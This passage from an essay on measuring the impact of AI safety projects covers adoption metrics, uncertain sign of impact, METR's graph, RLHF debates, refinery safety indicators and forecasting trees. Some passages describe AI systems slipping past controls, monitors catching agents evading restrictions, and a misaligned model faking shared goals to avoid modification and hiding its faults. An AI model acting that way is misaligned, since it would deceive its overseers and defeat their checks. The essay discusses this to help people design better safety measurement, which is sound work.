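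Other differences point the opposite way. The participants at the imaginary water plant could see what each option would do to the water. A founder can count users, citations or participants but has no comparable figure for existential risk. Attribute substitution is supposed to happen when the real question is hard to answer and an easier one is at hand, and whether a project has lowered existential risk is very hard to answer. Founders also choose the strategy, but the staff they hire later usually don't, so a new employee whose job is to fill a course may think about applications all day and rarely consider catastrophe.

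*Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, from NC State's ERM Initiative, reports that Wells Fargo now uses several customer-focused measures instead of one, to make surrogation (treating a metric as if it were the goal) less likely. A founder who reports users, citations and participants also has several measures, but they all count adoption. All three can rise while the project's effectiveness stays at zero, so adding another adoption count would help little.

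### How common is hidden failure?

Nobody knows why founders settle for users, citations and participants. Two analysts who compared AI safety YouTube channels by cost in 2025 complained that in AI safety "very few efforts are spent on measuring impact". They contrasted this with global health and animal welfare, where organisations run trials, evaluate charities and try to establish what would have happened otherwise. They found almost no public comparisons of AI safety projects' results, though they acknowledged that funders might compare them privately.

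MATS is a partial counterexample, because it publishes what its alumni do and has asked them what the programme changed. But MATS has hundreds of alumni to survey and staff to do it, so it is weak evidence about what a new project run by two people could measure. The complaint is too sweeping if "impact" means any outcome beyond adoption, but it holds if "impact" means a change in existential risk, since even MATS gives no figure for its effect on that risk.

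The complaint is about measurement, and a project that measures nothing can still be very effective. To show that hidden failure is common, someone would need evidence that many adopted projects do no good and that their founders haven't noticed. The 30 conversations behind Brinkman and plex's account can't establish that, because a founder whose failure is hidden will describe the project as a success, and an outside expert who calls it useless may be wrong.

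Brinkman and plex also argue that most projects probably have little, no or even negative impact, because a few projects account for most of the total. But the rest can still do some good when the total is this concentrated. Suppose 5 projects out of 100 produce 80% of the benefit. The other 95 still produce about 0.2% each on average, which could be well worth their cost if the total is large. Their founders might do better to join one of the top five, but the projects haven't failed in the hidden sense.

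To study this properly, researchers would sample projects, record what the founders tracked, and find out whether anything besides adoption had ever made them change course. Reviewers would also need to judge each project's effectiveness without knowing how popular it was. They would disagree about many projects, but the data on founders would still let us measure their habits rather than guess at them.

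### Counting users first can be sensible

Founders may also have a good reason to count users. A project that depends on other people using it has no impact if nobody does, so a team of two may count users first because that is the easiest way to find out whether to continue.

Suppose the team thinks its tool has a 20% chance of attracting users and, separately, a 30% chance of reducing risk if people do use it. Testing adoption takes two weeks and testing effectiveness takes ten, and the team stops if the first test fails. Testing then takes an average of 4 weeks if the team starts with adoption and 10.6 weeks if it starts with effectiveness. Often the team has to start with adoption anyway, because it can't study what a tool does for its users until it has some.

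Critics of metrics don't object to this kind of counting. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, which defends measurement, quotes the historian Jerry Muller, one of the best-known critics, as saying the problem is excessive and inappropriate measurement rather than measurement itself.

The argument for looking for users first depends on the effectiveness test being slow. Brinkman and plex say that experts can often name specific reasons why an idea is unlikely to help. If half a day of conversations with experts has a 30% chance of exposing a fatal flaw, the team should have those conversations before it looks for users. The two checks then take 1.5 weeks on average, compared with about 2 weeks in the other order.

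In the first months, a founder who uses adoption as an easy first test will track the same numbers as one who has settled for adoption. Their metrics should differ once users arrive, because the first founder then knows that people will use the project and has a reason to test something else. If a team has had 5,000 users for two years and still reports only its user count, the need for an easy first test no longer explains that choice, although the team may simply not know what else to measure.

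## Can a widely used project leave existential risk unchanged or raise it?

A team with 5,000 users and no other evidence can't tell whether its project lowers existential risk, does nothing or raises it.

### Putting a sign into the equation

The equation Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness still holds when effectiveness is negative, but founders rarely know the sign. They can allow for both by splitting effectiveness into a good case and a bad one:

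Expected impact = adoption × (p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm)

Here p is the chance that the project helps, benefit is how much each user lowers the risk if it does, and harm is how much each user raises the risk if it doesn't. Suppose p is 0.51 and benefit and harm are both one unit. On average, each user then lowers the risk by 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 units.

| Users | Expected impact | If the project helps | If it harms |
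|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +20 | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| 10,000 | +200 | +10,000 | −10,000 |

Ten times the users makes both the expected gain and the possible harm ten times as large, so the possible harm is 50 times the expected gain in both rows. The chance of harm stays at 49% because all the users have the same product, so adding more doesn't average out the risk. For example, a course that misleads its first thousand students will probably mislead the next nine thousand.

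With p at 0.51, the expected gain also becomes a loss if the harm is more than about 4% larger than the benefit, and nobody can estimate either that precisely. With p at 0.60, the harm would have to exceed 1.5 times the benefit. Raising p from 0.51 to 0.60 increases the expected impact of each user from 0.02 to 0.20 units. This raises the total expected impact as much as finding ten times as many users would, and it makes harm less likely without making it larger.

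The equation leaves out the possibility that a project changes nothing. If the chance of no change is 95%, and the 51 to 49 split applies only to the remaining 5%, each user is worth 0.001 units on average. A project that changes nothing doesn't endanger anyone, but it still uses money and staff.

### A safety tool that works and still raises the risk

Suppose a developer will release a new AI system only if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%. It estimates 8% and holds the system back. Then a safety team supplies a tool that halves that chance, and the developer releases the system at 4%. The tool worked as promised and the developer's estimate was correct, but the risk from this system rose from about zero to 4%.

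If the developer would have released the system anyway, the same tool would have cut the risk from 8% to 4%. The tool might also have helped if a less careful rival would soon have released something similar. Whether the tool raises or lowers risk depends on what the developer and its rivals would have done without it, which user counts don't measure. A founder also can't assume that a developer will only release a system when the risk is worth taking for everyone, because the company keeps the profits from a release that endangers the whole world.

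### Karnofsky's "worse than 51/49"

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described other ways safety work could backfire. An alignment method might look so exciting that people drop another approach that would have worked. It might also give them false confidence, or help a small group of humans seize power with obedient AI. A safety researcher might annoy an important person at the wrong moment.

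In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone could be reasonably sure that a project was beneficial, say 60 to 40, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tended to think they were "worse than 51/49", and that the figure will move towards "50+ε%", meaning barely above half, as people learn about more considerations. The often repeated claim that he sees a 49% chance that his actions make things worse is a paraphrase of this answer.

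Karnofsky was answering a broader question than whether a project lowers existential risk. He was considering the whole future over billions of years, including how much suffering it contains and whether permanent human control would be good. Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was about right for work on alignment or security if people judged it 20 to 50 years from now. Karnofsky agreed that such odds become more reasonable as the scope narrows, but added that most people who go into AI hope for something bigger. Neither had data, so a founder shouldn't treat 0.51 as a measured value in the equation.

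The odds also apply to one person choosing one project. Wiblin objected that doubling all the work in the field would surely be better than a coin toss, and Karnofsky agreed, because errors partly cancel out in a larger sample. If 151 projects (about as many as the organisations Kidd counted) each had an independent 51% chance of helping, with equal stakes, the chance that more of them helped than harmed would be about 60%. With 10,001 projects, it would be about 98%.

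That calculation depends on the projects failing for unrelated reasons. If most of them share one mistaken belief about how AI will develop, adding more projects mainly repeats the mistake. Karnofsky is still excited to work on AI safety and thinks AI is probably the most important area to work in, though he accepts that his total impact may be negative.

### Clifton steps down

Jesse Clifton, who had led the Center on Long-Term Risk, drew a more drastic conclusion. The center tries to prevent s-risks, which are outcomes that involve suffering on an enormous scale. In January 2025, he wrote in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* that he had become increasingly convinced by arguments that "we are clueless about the sign" of such work, meaning whether it can be expected to reduce or increase total suffering. He had believed for six years that nothing in the world mattered more,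 but he now didn't think it made sense for him to lead the organisation.

A clueless founder has no good reason to choose any particular p, unlike one who believes the odds are 51 to 49. Suppose every value from 0.4 to 0.6 seems equally defensible. With equal stakes, the expected impact could be anywhere from −200 to +200 units for 1,000 users, and from −2,000 to +2,000 for 10,000 users. Finding more users widens the range but doesn't show whether the expected impact is positive or negative.

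The other researchers on the Center's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but still thought the work should continue, and it did. *Center on Long-Term Risk annual review and fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked donors for $400,000 for the following year. Clifton stayed on part-time and took a second job leading grantmaking on animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this work avoided the same problem.

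His statement is about suffering rather than extinction, so it isn't direct evidence about most AI safety projects. He did say it was plausible that people should also consider themselves clueless about efforts to improve total welfare. A founder with a narrower goal, such as stopping one kind of accident in the next ten years, has fewer consequences to predict. But she still has to explain why preventing those accidents would reduce existential risk, and the developer's 5% release rule is an example of how it might not.

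### Did METR's graph help the wrong people?

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, produced what may be the most famous graph in AI safety. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon, to express AI abilities in human terms, because the practical meaning of ordinary benchmark scores was unclear. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In later notes on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives the long-run trend as a doubling of the time horizon every six to seven months.

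In 2026, a researcher who had contributed a task to METR's test suite argued that the success of METR's graph had probably increased existential risk, though the researcher was unsure. The researcher started by asking whose decisions the graph informs. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-running AI agents the one exponential curve to bet on, and extrapolated METR's trend to agents that could do a full year of expert work by 2034. Since venture capitalists tend to follow one another, the researcher thought the graph had probably brought more money into AI development.

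The researcher also compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become almost a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it. A published trend in AI could become a target in the same way. The researcher argued that the public would gain little from the graph, because many people use AI every day and already know roughly what it can do.

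The graph raised the risk this way only if investors put in more money because of it, the money sped up dangerous AI, and the lost time mattered more than anything the graph taught people about safety. Sequoia's article is weak evidence even for the first of these conditions, because an investor who had already decided to buy may have picked the graph to illustrate that decision. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports the same exponential improvement in many other measures, including revenue, which investors can follow without a safety organisation's help.

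One commenter replied that the graph came out on 19 March 2025, so it can't have caused the progress it originally described. That is true, but the researcher was worried about what happened afterwards. According to METR, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. This acceleration could support the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but METR warns that few of its longer tasks have measured human times, so it may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Even if the acceleration is real, its timing doesn't show that the graph caused it.

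The researcher offered what seemed the best counter-argument, that governments also learn from the graph and are probably more likely than companies to act in their citizens' interests. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had used evidence of this kind to argue for stronger safeguards. The scenario *AI 2027* also used the graph to help forecast when AI might automate coding. None of this shows that the graph led a government to make a better decision.

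According to an informal summary of its strategy, METR aims to keep the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. It tries to be boring and neutral, and to explain rather than persuade. Some of the benefit is supposed to come later, if politicians become much more willing to act and need reliable information. The researcher would prefer evaluations that imply how AI ought to develop, such as tests of whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because these are harder for an investor to use as a sales pitch. But officials and companies who would ignore a campaigner may listen to a neutral organisation, so METR could become less useful if it took a side.

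METR has also tried to correct exaggerated readings. Its 2026 notes gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR explained that people can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. It also called it fraught to speculate about what horizons of months or years would mean. The notes came out in the same month as Sequoia's forecast but probably reached far fewer investors.

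Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could give two groups of investors the same file on AI, with revenue figures and benchmark scores, add METR's graph to one group's copy, and compare how much each group would invest. They could run the same experiment with officials and compare which safeguards each group supports. They could also check records of investment decisions from before and after March 2025 to see whether the graph changed the size of real deals, and developers' planning documents to see whether anyone used time horizons as targets. We would then know roughly how much the graph affected investment and policy, but we would still have to judge how much a billion dollars of investment raises existential risk and how much a new safeguard lowers it.

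### The older dispute over human feedback

AI safety researchers have argued for longer about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard part of training chatbots. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to give answers the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He had wanted to move on to harder problems, such as how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. Many proposed solutions to those problems use the same ingredients as RLHF, and he thought researchers would learn more about how simple human feedback fails by building it than by speculating about it.

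The main criticism of Christiano was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, so dangerous systems arrive sooner. He replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, that other methods worked nearly as well, and that someone would have developed it anyway. In a footnote he added long after publishing the post, he guessed that all his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses roughly agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

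Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disputed the claim that human feedback mattered little to profits. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier and by one estimate already had 100 million monthly users. Habryka guessed that its release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano thought that a version trained on good example conversations, without the ratings step, would have had much the same effect. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations and made it easy for many people to try, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

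Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the figures than about the conclusions. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks.

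If METR's graph had raised AI investment by 0.1%, the same conversion implies that it would have brought advanced AI forward by about seven or eight hours, or a day or two with Habryka's multiplier. Both the conversion and the 0.1% are guesses, but they show that a project can influence investors and still change the date very little.

Later evidence suggests that Christiano underrated the technique's commercial importance. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he considered commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it with the next best method, but he was relying on an outsider's guess. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, cited OpenAI's own tests, in which raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times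 its size. Ngo notes in a footnote that the small model may have learned to please those particular raters, which would exaggerate the gap.

Ngo's more damaging point is about the claim that someone else would have done the work anyway. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who wanted to make AI safe led much of the early work on training chatbots with human feedback. If each continued because the others would do it anyway, each may have been right, but together they still made it happen sooner. A single researcher's counterfactual impact can be close to zero even when the group's impact is large.

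Christiano also argued that holding back would create an overhang, a gap between what AI could do and what people had got it to do. Progress would be slower at first, then more sudden and dangerous when people closed the gap. Ngo objected that safety researchers had used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, until almost nothing was left that could slow progress later. He is right that the argument can excuse nearly any acceleration, but it could still be correct in a particular case. Anyone who relies on it should name what will limit progress later and what observation would prove them wrong.

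None of this settles whether work on human feedback raised existential risk. The evidence on Sydney and on OpenAI's small model is about how useful the technique was, which affects the size of both the benefit and the harm. If others would have developed it a year later, both are smaller, because the early researchers brought forward only a year of safety lessons and a year of commercial progress. Judging whether the work raised or lowered risk requires comparing what researchers learned in that time with the danger of having less time overall. Christiano thinks the lessons outweighed the danger. Ngo says he can't reliably judge whether faster progress was bad for the world, and mainly blames researchers for not discussing honestly what had happened.

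### Selling training environments

A training environment is a set of tasks with an automatic grader, which developers use to train a model by trial and error. METR points out that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment. A safety test can therefore end up being used to train models. This is a further problem for safety benchmarks whose scores already rise as models become more capable.

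Companies that sell these environments to frontier developers already have the customers a safety founder would want. If an environment teaches models to report their own mistakes honestly, those customers can use it in the systems that matter most. If an environment teaches models to carry out long software projects with less supervision, it could speed up AI development at the same companies. Two sellers could therefore have the same customers and equal revenue while one lowers existential risk and the other raises it. Many environments would do some of both, because a model that reports its mistakes is also easier to sell.

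In the discussion under his essay on founders, Ryan Kidd said he thought it was relatively hard for an AI safety start-up to do significant harm, especially harm that outweighs its expected benefits. The whole economy is already pushing AI capabilities forward, so one small company adds little. He named a new frontier AI company and a toxic advocacy group as clear exceptions, and wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras, two training-environment companies, might be exceptions too.

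Kidd was replying to a critic who thought safety founders should avoid risk. Investors like bold founders because investors can't lose more than they put in. Suppose an investor puts one unit into each of ten companies. If one returns 100 units and the other nine fail, the investor is 90 units ahead. But if a donor supports ten safety projects, and one lowers existential risk by 100 units, eight do nothing and one raises it by 100 units, the net change in risk is zero, even though the best project was as successful as the investor's best company.

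Kidd's argument is convincing for a small course or an ordinary research group, which would struggle to speed up a global industry. It is weaker for a company that supplies something frontier developers are short of, because even a small supplier can speed them up. His examples fit that distinction, though neither he nor the critic offered any figures. A founder in this business could at least find out how buyers use each environment and whether they would have built it themselves within a few months.

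### The unilateralist's curse

Some projects do harm as soon as any one team goes ahead, for example by publishing a method that makes AI agents much more capable. Suppose ten teams could each carry out such a project, it would do more harm than good, and each team independently has a 90% chance of realising this. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member has often made a mistake.

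Giving every team a veto would instead block many good ideas. If each team still had a 90% chance of judging a good idea correctly, all ten would approve it only 35% of the time. A majority vote would do much better, since at least six of the ten would approve the harmful idea only about once in 7,000 cases if their errors were independent. Teams that read the same forums and have the same funders will often make the same mistake, so a real vote would be less reliable.

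A founder can usually take the simpler step of asking whether other people have considered the idea. Suppose she starts at 50% that the idea is good, and she and two other teams each judge ideas correctly 90% of the time. If she likes the idea but learns that both teams rejected it, she should give it only a 10% chance of being good. If they had never thought of it, she would learn nothing from their silence, and she might have found something useful that everyone else had overlooked.

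People rarely announce the projects they have decided against. A researcher commenting on *What just happened?* recalled that in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models better at acting as agents. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping its staff and raising money. The next team to have those ideas would have found no paper warning against them and would have had to ask the group directly.

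## How can a distant outcome be broken into steps that can be checked now?

Oil refinery managers face a smaller version of the founder's problem. Major explosions are rare, so managers can go years without one and still not know whether their plant is safe. They have to track some other measure of safety, and the one BP chose was a poor guide.

### What BP measured before Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its five US refineries. The Baker Panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found serious weaknesses at all five (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

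The panel separated two kinds of safety. Personal safety means avoiding slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can end in a fire or an explosion. Precautions against falls, such as holding a handrail, don't stop pipes from corroding. BP mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, and it took their improvement as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe. The panel concluded that relying on injury rates had given BP false confidence.

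BP also had better data but made little use of it. It tracked some figures relevant to process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. BP merged the figures as they moved up the company, so senior managers no longer saw separate results for each refinery. Its auditors concentrated on whether the legally required systems existed rather than whether they worked, and some faults turned up in audit after audit.

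The panel's charter ruled out investigating the cause of the accident, so its findings don't establish that better indicators would have prevented it. But they show that a company can keep improving on a safety measure while remaining exposed to its worst danger. User counts are a weaker measure than BP's injury rates, which at least tracked some kind of harm.

### Four tiers of warning

The panel told BP to track both lagging indicators, which record failures after they happen, and leading indicators, which change early enough for someone to act. Others in the industry were already working on definitions. According to *Process Safety Metrics*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), they published a set in December 2007 that became the basis of a formal standard from API, the American oil and gas trade association, in April 2010. The 2021 edition of that standard, *Recommended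 Practice 754*, sorts indicators into four tiers. The AI column below is only a suggested translation.

| Tier | At a refinery | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with greater consequences | An AI system gets past its controls and does serious harm |
| 2 | A leak with lesser consequences | An AI system gets past its controls and does minor harm |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as a relief valve having to open | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to get around its restrictions |
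| 4 | Poor operating discipline | Staff skip a test before a release or leave alerts unread |

API wrote standard definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 so that companies can report them publicly. Companies define Tiers 3 and 4 for themselves, because each plant has different barriers against an accident. Keim, testifying for API to the Chemical Safety Board, said that the standard requires companies to use indicators at all four tiers, and that they should learn the most from Tiers 3 and 4. API excludes slips, trips and falls, so a company can't repeat BP's mistake of treating fewer such injuries as progress in preventing major accidents.

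The ranking relies on the idea that small failures come before big ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, suggests that a serious event might be imminent when minor ones become more frequent. BP's experience shows why this holds only for some small events. A fall in the car park and a leaking pipe are both minor accidents, but only the leak shares its causes with an explosion.

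### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is to count events that share their causes with the catastrophe. A founder worried about AI systems escaping human control should count attempts to get around restrictions rather than offensive chatbot answers, even though offensive answers are much easier to collect.

It also makes sense to watch several tiers at once. The number of existential catastrophes will stay at zero until it is too late, so Tier 1 alone is useless. Tier 4 alone is misleading, because a developer's staff could complete every test on time even if the tests were worthless. BP's habit of merging its figures is also a reason to be wary of industry averages, which can look good while one developer is careless.

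The statistics carry over to AI much less well. If a refinery goes from 40 small leaks a year to 80, and its staff report them as carefully as before, it has almost certainly become worse at containing its chemicals. Engineers can also study each leak, and the next one will involve much the same pipes and physics. AI developers have fewer comparable failures to study, and they replace their systems so often that last year's failures may not resemble next year's.

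AI systems might also hide their faults. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of them accepted, at least to some degree, the story of a takeover by misaligned AI. In the usual version, the system may pretend to share its developers' goals so that nobody modifies it. Few small failures might come before such a catastrophe, and a fall in the number of observed failures could mean that AI systems had become better at hiding them.

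Other experts in McLean's interviews worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. Those dangers would probably produce more small signs as they develop, so a tiered approach should suit them better.

### A chain whose links can fail

A founder can check a theory of change if its steps are specific enough to turn out false. "Developers will use our tool and AI will become safer" is too vague, because almost anything that happens is compatible with it. Each step needs a claim, the probability that the claim is true if the earlier steps hold, an observation that would count against the claim, and a date for checking it.

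Imagine a team that makes an evaluation tool, software that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It has 5,000 users, mostly students and hobbyists. The team hopes to lower existential risk by helping a frontier developer discover a danger before it releases a model. In October 2026 the team writes down its chain:

| Claim | Probability if the claims above are true | What would count against it | Check by |
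|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer uses the tool | 0.5 | No developer has run it on its own models | January 2027 |
| The developer runs it before releases | 0.4 | The developer releases two models without running it | June 2027 |
| The developer learns something new from it | 0.3 | The developer already knew of every problem the tool flags | September 2027 |
| The developer changes a decision because of it | 0.2 | Nobody can name a release, safeguard or training run that changed | December 2027 |

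Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, so the team thinks there is about a 1.2% chance that its tool will change a frontier developer's decision. The calculation doesn't include the tool's 5,000 users, so the result would still be 0.012 if another 45,000 students downloaded it. If the team hopes that popularity will attract a developer, it should check whether it has attracted one.

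The 0.3 is the chance that a developer learns something from the tool, given the condition in the second column that it has already made the tool part of its release process. Such a developer probably has a capable safety team and its own tests, so it may be harder to surprise than the average user.

The team can update its estimate as evidence comes in. When a developer starts using the tool, the estimate doubles to 0.024. It rises to 0.06 if the developer then runs the tool before releases, and to 0.2 if the developer also learns something new. If any step fails, the project can't reduce risk in this way until the team finds a way around that step.

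Some of these checks need preparation. After the tool flags a problem, the developer's staff may mistakenly believe they already knew about it, or they may say it was news to them just to be polite. Before the staff run the tool, the team can ask them to list the problems they know about, then compare that list with the problems the tool flags to avoid both errors.

The result of 0.012 is much less reliable than it looks. If all four probabilities were 1.5 times too high, the true figure would be about 0.002, and if they were all 1.5 times too low, it would be about 0.06. Long chains can also make the estimate too pessimistic, because small underestimates compound. If someone sets each of four probabilities a fifth too low, the product is 59% too low, and if they split the same story into eight links and set each a fifth too low, it is 83% too low. The chain also covers only one route, and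 a regulator might use the tool even if no developer does. The separate links are therefore more useful than the total, which is best treated as a rough figure.

This chain has four claims and would take an afternoon to write, and by January the team would know whether the first claim was true. A few of the experts McLean interviewed thought that people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact. That criticism is fair if nobody ever checks the theory.

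### From a changed decision to lower risk

The table stops at a changed decision because the step from there to a lower chance of catastrophe depends mostly on argument. The team has to name the accident it thinks would have happened, explain why the developer's other safeguards would have missed it, and say why a less careful rival wouldn't have caused the same accident a few months later.

Two of McLean's questions to the experts help here. He asked them to imagine that AI safety work had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what people had done to prevent it. He also asked which activity would reduce existential risk the most, how, and whether it could backfire. A founder who can't tell a believable story that includes her own project probably has a weak last link.

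Tests that examine a model's behaviour from outside were among the research directions the experts were most excited about, which is some encouragement for the evaluation team. But McLean chose a varied group rather than a representative one, all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and their views are more than two years old. Their enthusiasm for a type of research is also weak evidence about one particular tool.

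The chain needs a separate estimate of the chance of backfiring, because a reassuring result might persuade the developer to release a model sooner. Suppose six in ten changed decisions add a safeguard, the other four bring a release forward, and each matters equally. The 0.012 then falls to a net 0.012 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.0024, and it would be negative if the proportions were reversed.

After the developer has fixed a problem, the team can check part of this step by testing the new model on fresh tasks that the team has kept private. If the model passes the old tests and fails the new ones, the developer has only taught it to pass the old ones. Passing both sets would show that the behaviour has really changed, but not that the old behaviour would have led to a catastrophe.

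### Which link to check first

A team can often look for evidence about later links before the earlier ones have happened, which can save a lot of time compared with checking the links in order. For example, it could ask people who have worked on releases at frontier developers whether an outside test had ever changed a decision there. It could also plant dangerous behaviours in a freely available model and see whether its tool finds any that existing tests miss.

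The team should first check the links that are likely to fail and quick to test. If it would stop at the first failure, it can find the best order by dividing the time each check takes by the chance that the link fails, then running the checks from the lowest result to the highest.

| Link | Weeks to check | Chance of failure | Weeks ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a decision | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
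| Runs it before releases | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Uses the tool | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Learns something new | 6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |

The times are invented, and the chances of failure come from the chain. Checking the steps in the table's order takes 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.04 × 6 ≈ 1.7 weeks on average. Checking them in the chain's original order takes about 4.8 weeks, mainly because the team always spends three weeks looking for a developer before it asks whether developers ever act on such results.

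This calculation assumes that each check is decisive, but early checks rarely are. Former employees may forget cases in which a test mattered, or exaggerate them to please a founder. After a discouraging week of conversations, it makes sense to lower the probability, say from 0.2 to 0.1, which halves the probability of the whole chain to 0.006. The team can then decide whether to redesign the tool, for example by writing tests for a decision that developers already say they find difficult, and can use a stop rule to decide when to give up.

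### Early events that would move a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has applied a similar idea to the probability of a catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early events that would be most informative to forecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as AI reducing the world's population below 5,000.

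The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term predictions. Each person first estimated the probability of extinction, then named plausible events, usually at three successive dates, that would substantially change that estimate. They also gave the probability they would assign if each event happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event occurs.

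Question writers, including the interviewers, turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues familiar with the experts' views also ranked the questions. The researchers then used a shortlist in longer surveys of the superforecasters and of 11 experts.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects to change their mind on learning the answer. A shocking event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen, and so does a likely event that would hardly change anyone's view. If C is the early event and U is extinction, the formula is:

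Value = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability has moved. For a move from p to q, it is q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The most that any question could score is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). Dividing the question's value by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question should resolve.

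For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or something similarly important. If that happened, the superforecaster would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't happen, the probability would have to fall to about 0.05%.

- If the event happens: 0.005 × 0.3666 ≈ 0.00183
- If it doesn't: 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.00015
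- Share of the maximum: 0.00198 ÷ 0.00791 ≈ 25%

The score is high because half of the risk this person saw came from scenarios in which that one event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, which is half of 0.1%).

To test the method, McCaslin and colleagues used the superforecasters' answers to compare 13 of their own questions with 10 popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, a difference that chance would produce about 2.5% of the time. Among questions with later dates, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily have been chance. The highest score was 6.3%, for a question about AI accidentally killing more than a million people without an effective response, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

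The comparison is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular question. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, and one person's answer of 25% accounts for most of the 3.55% average for the event about people losing access to money or elections. Without that answer, the average for the researchers' 2030 questions would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%. It isn't surprising that the researchers' questions beat the popular ones, because forecasting sites don't select questions for this purpose.

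Even at 1.2%, someone who learned the answer to a typical 2030 question would expect nearly 99% of their uncertainty about extinction to remain. The average forecasts were also unstable. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk between surveys, which raised the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%.

The same event can also move people's estimates of the risk in opposite directions. One question was whether the world would still lack an AI system that was both generally capable and aligned by 2070. The experts rated this as very informative and would on average raise their estimate of the risk by half if it happened. The superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they thought it would mean that nobody had built such capable AI. A founder considering an indicator should therefore ask why it would change people's estimates.

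Founders who adopt these indicators as goals face another problem, because McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the early events to cause the catastrophe. For example, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimate by 2.5 if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubled every two years until 2030. A project that persuaded companies to report their revenue differently could make this indicator look better without making anyone safer.

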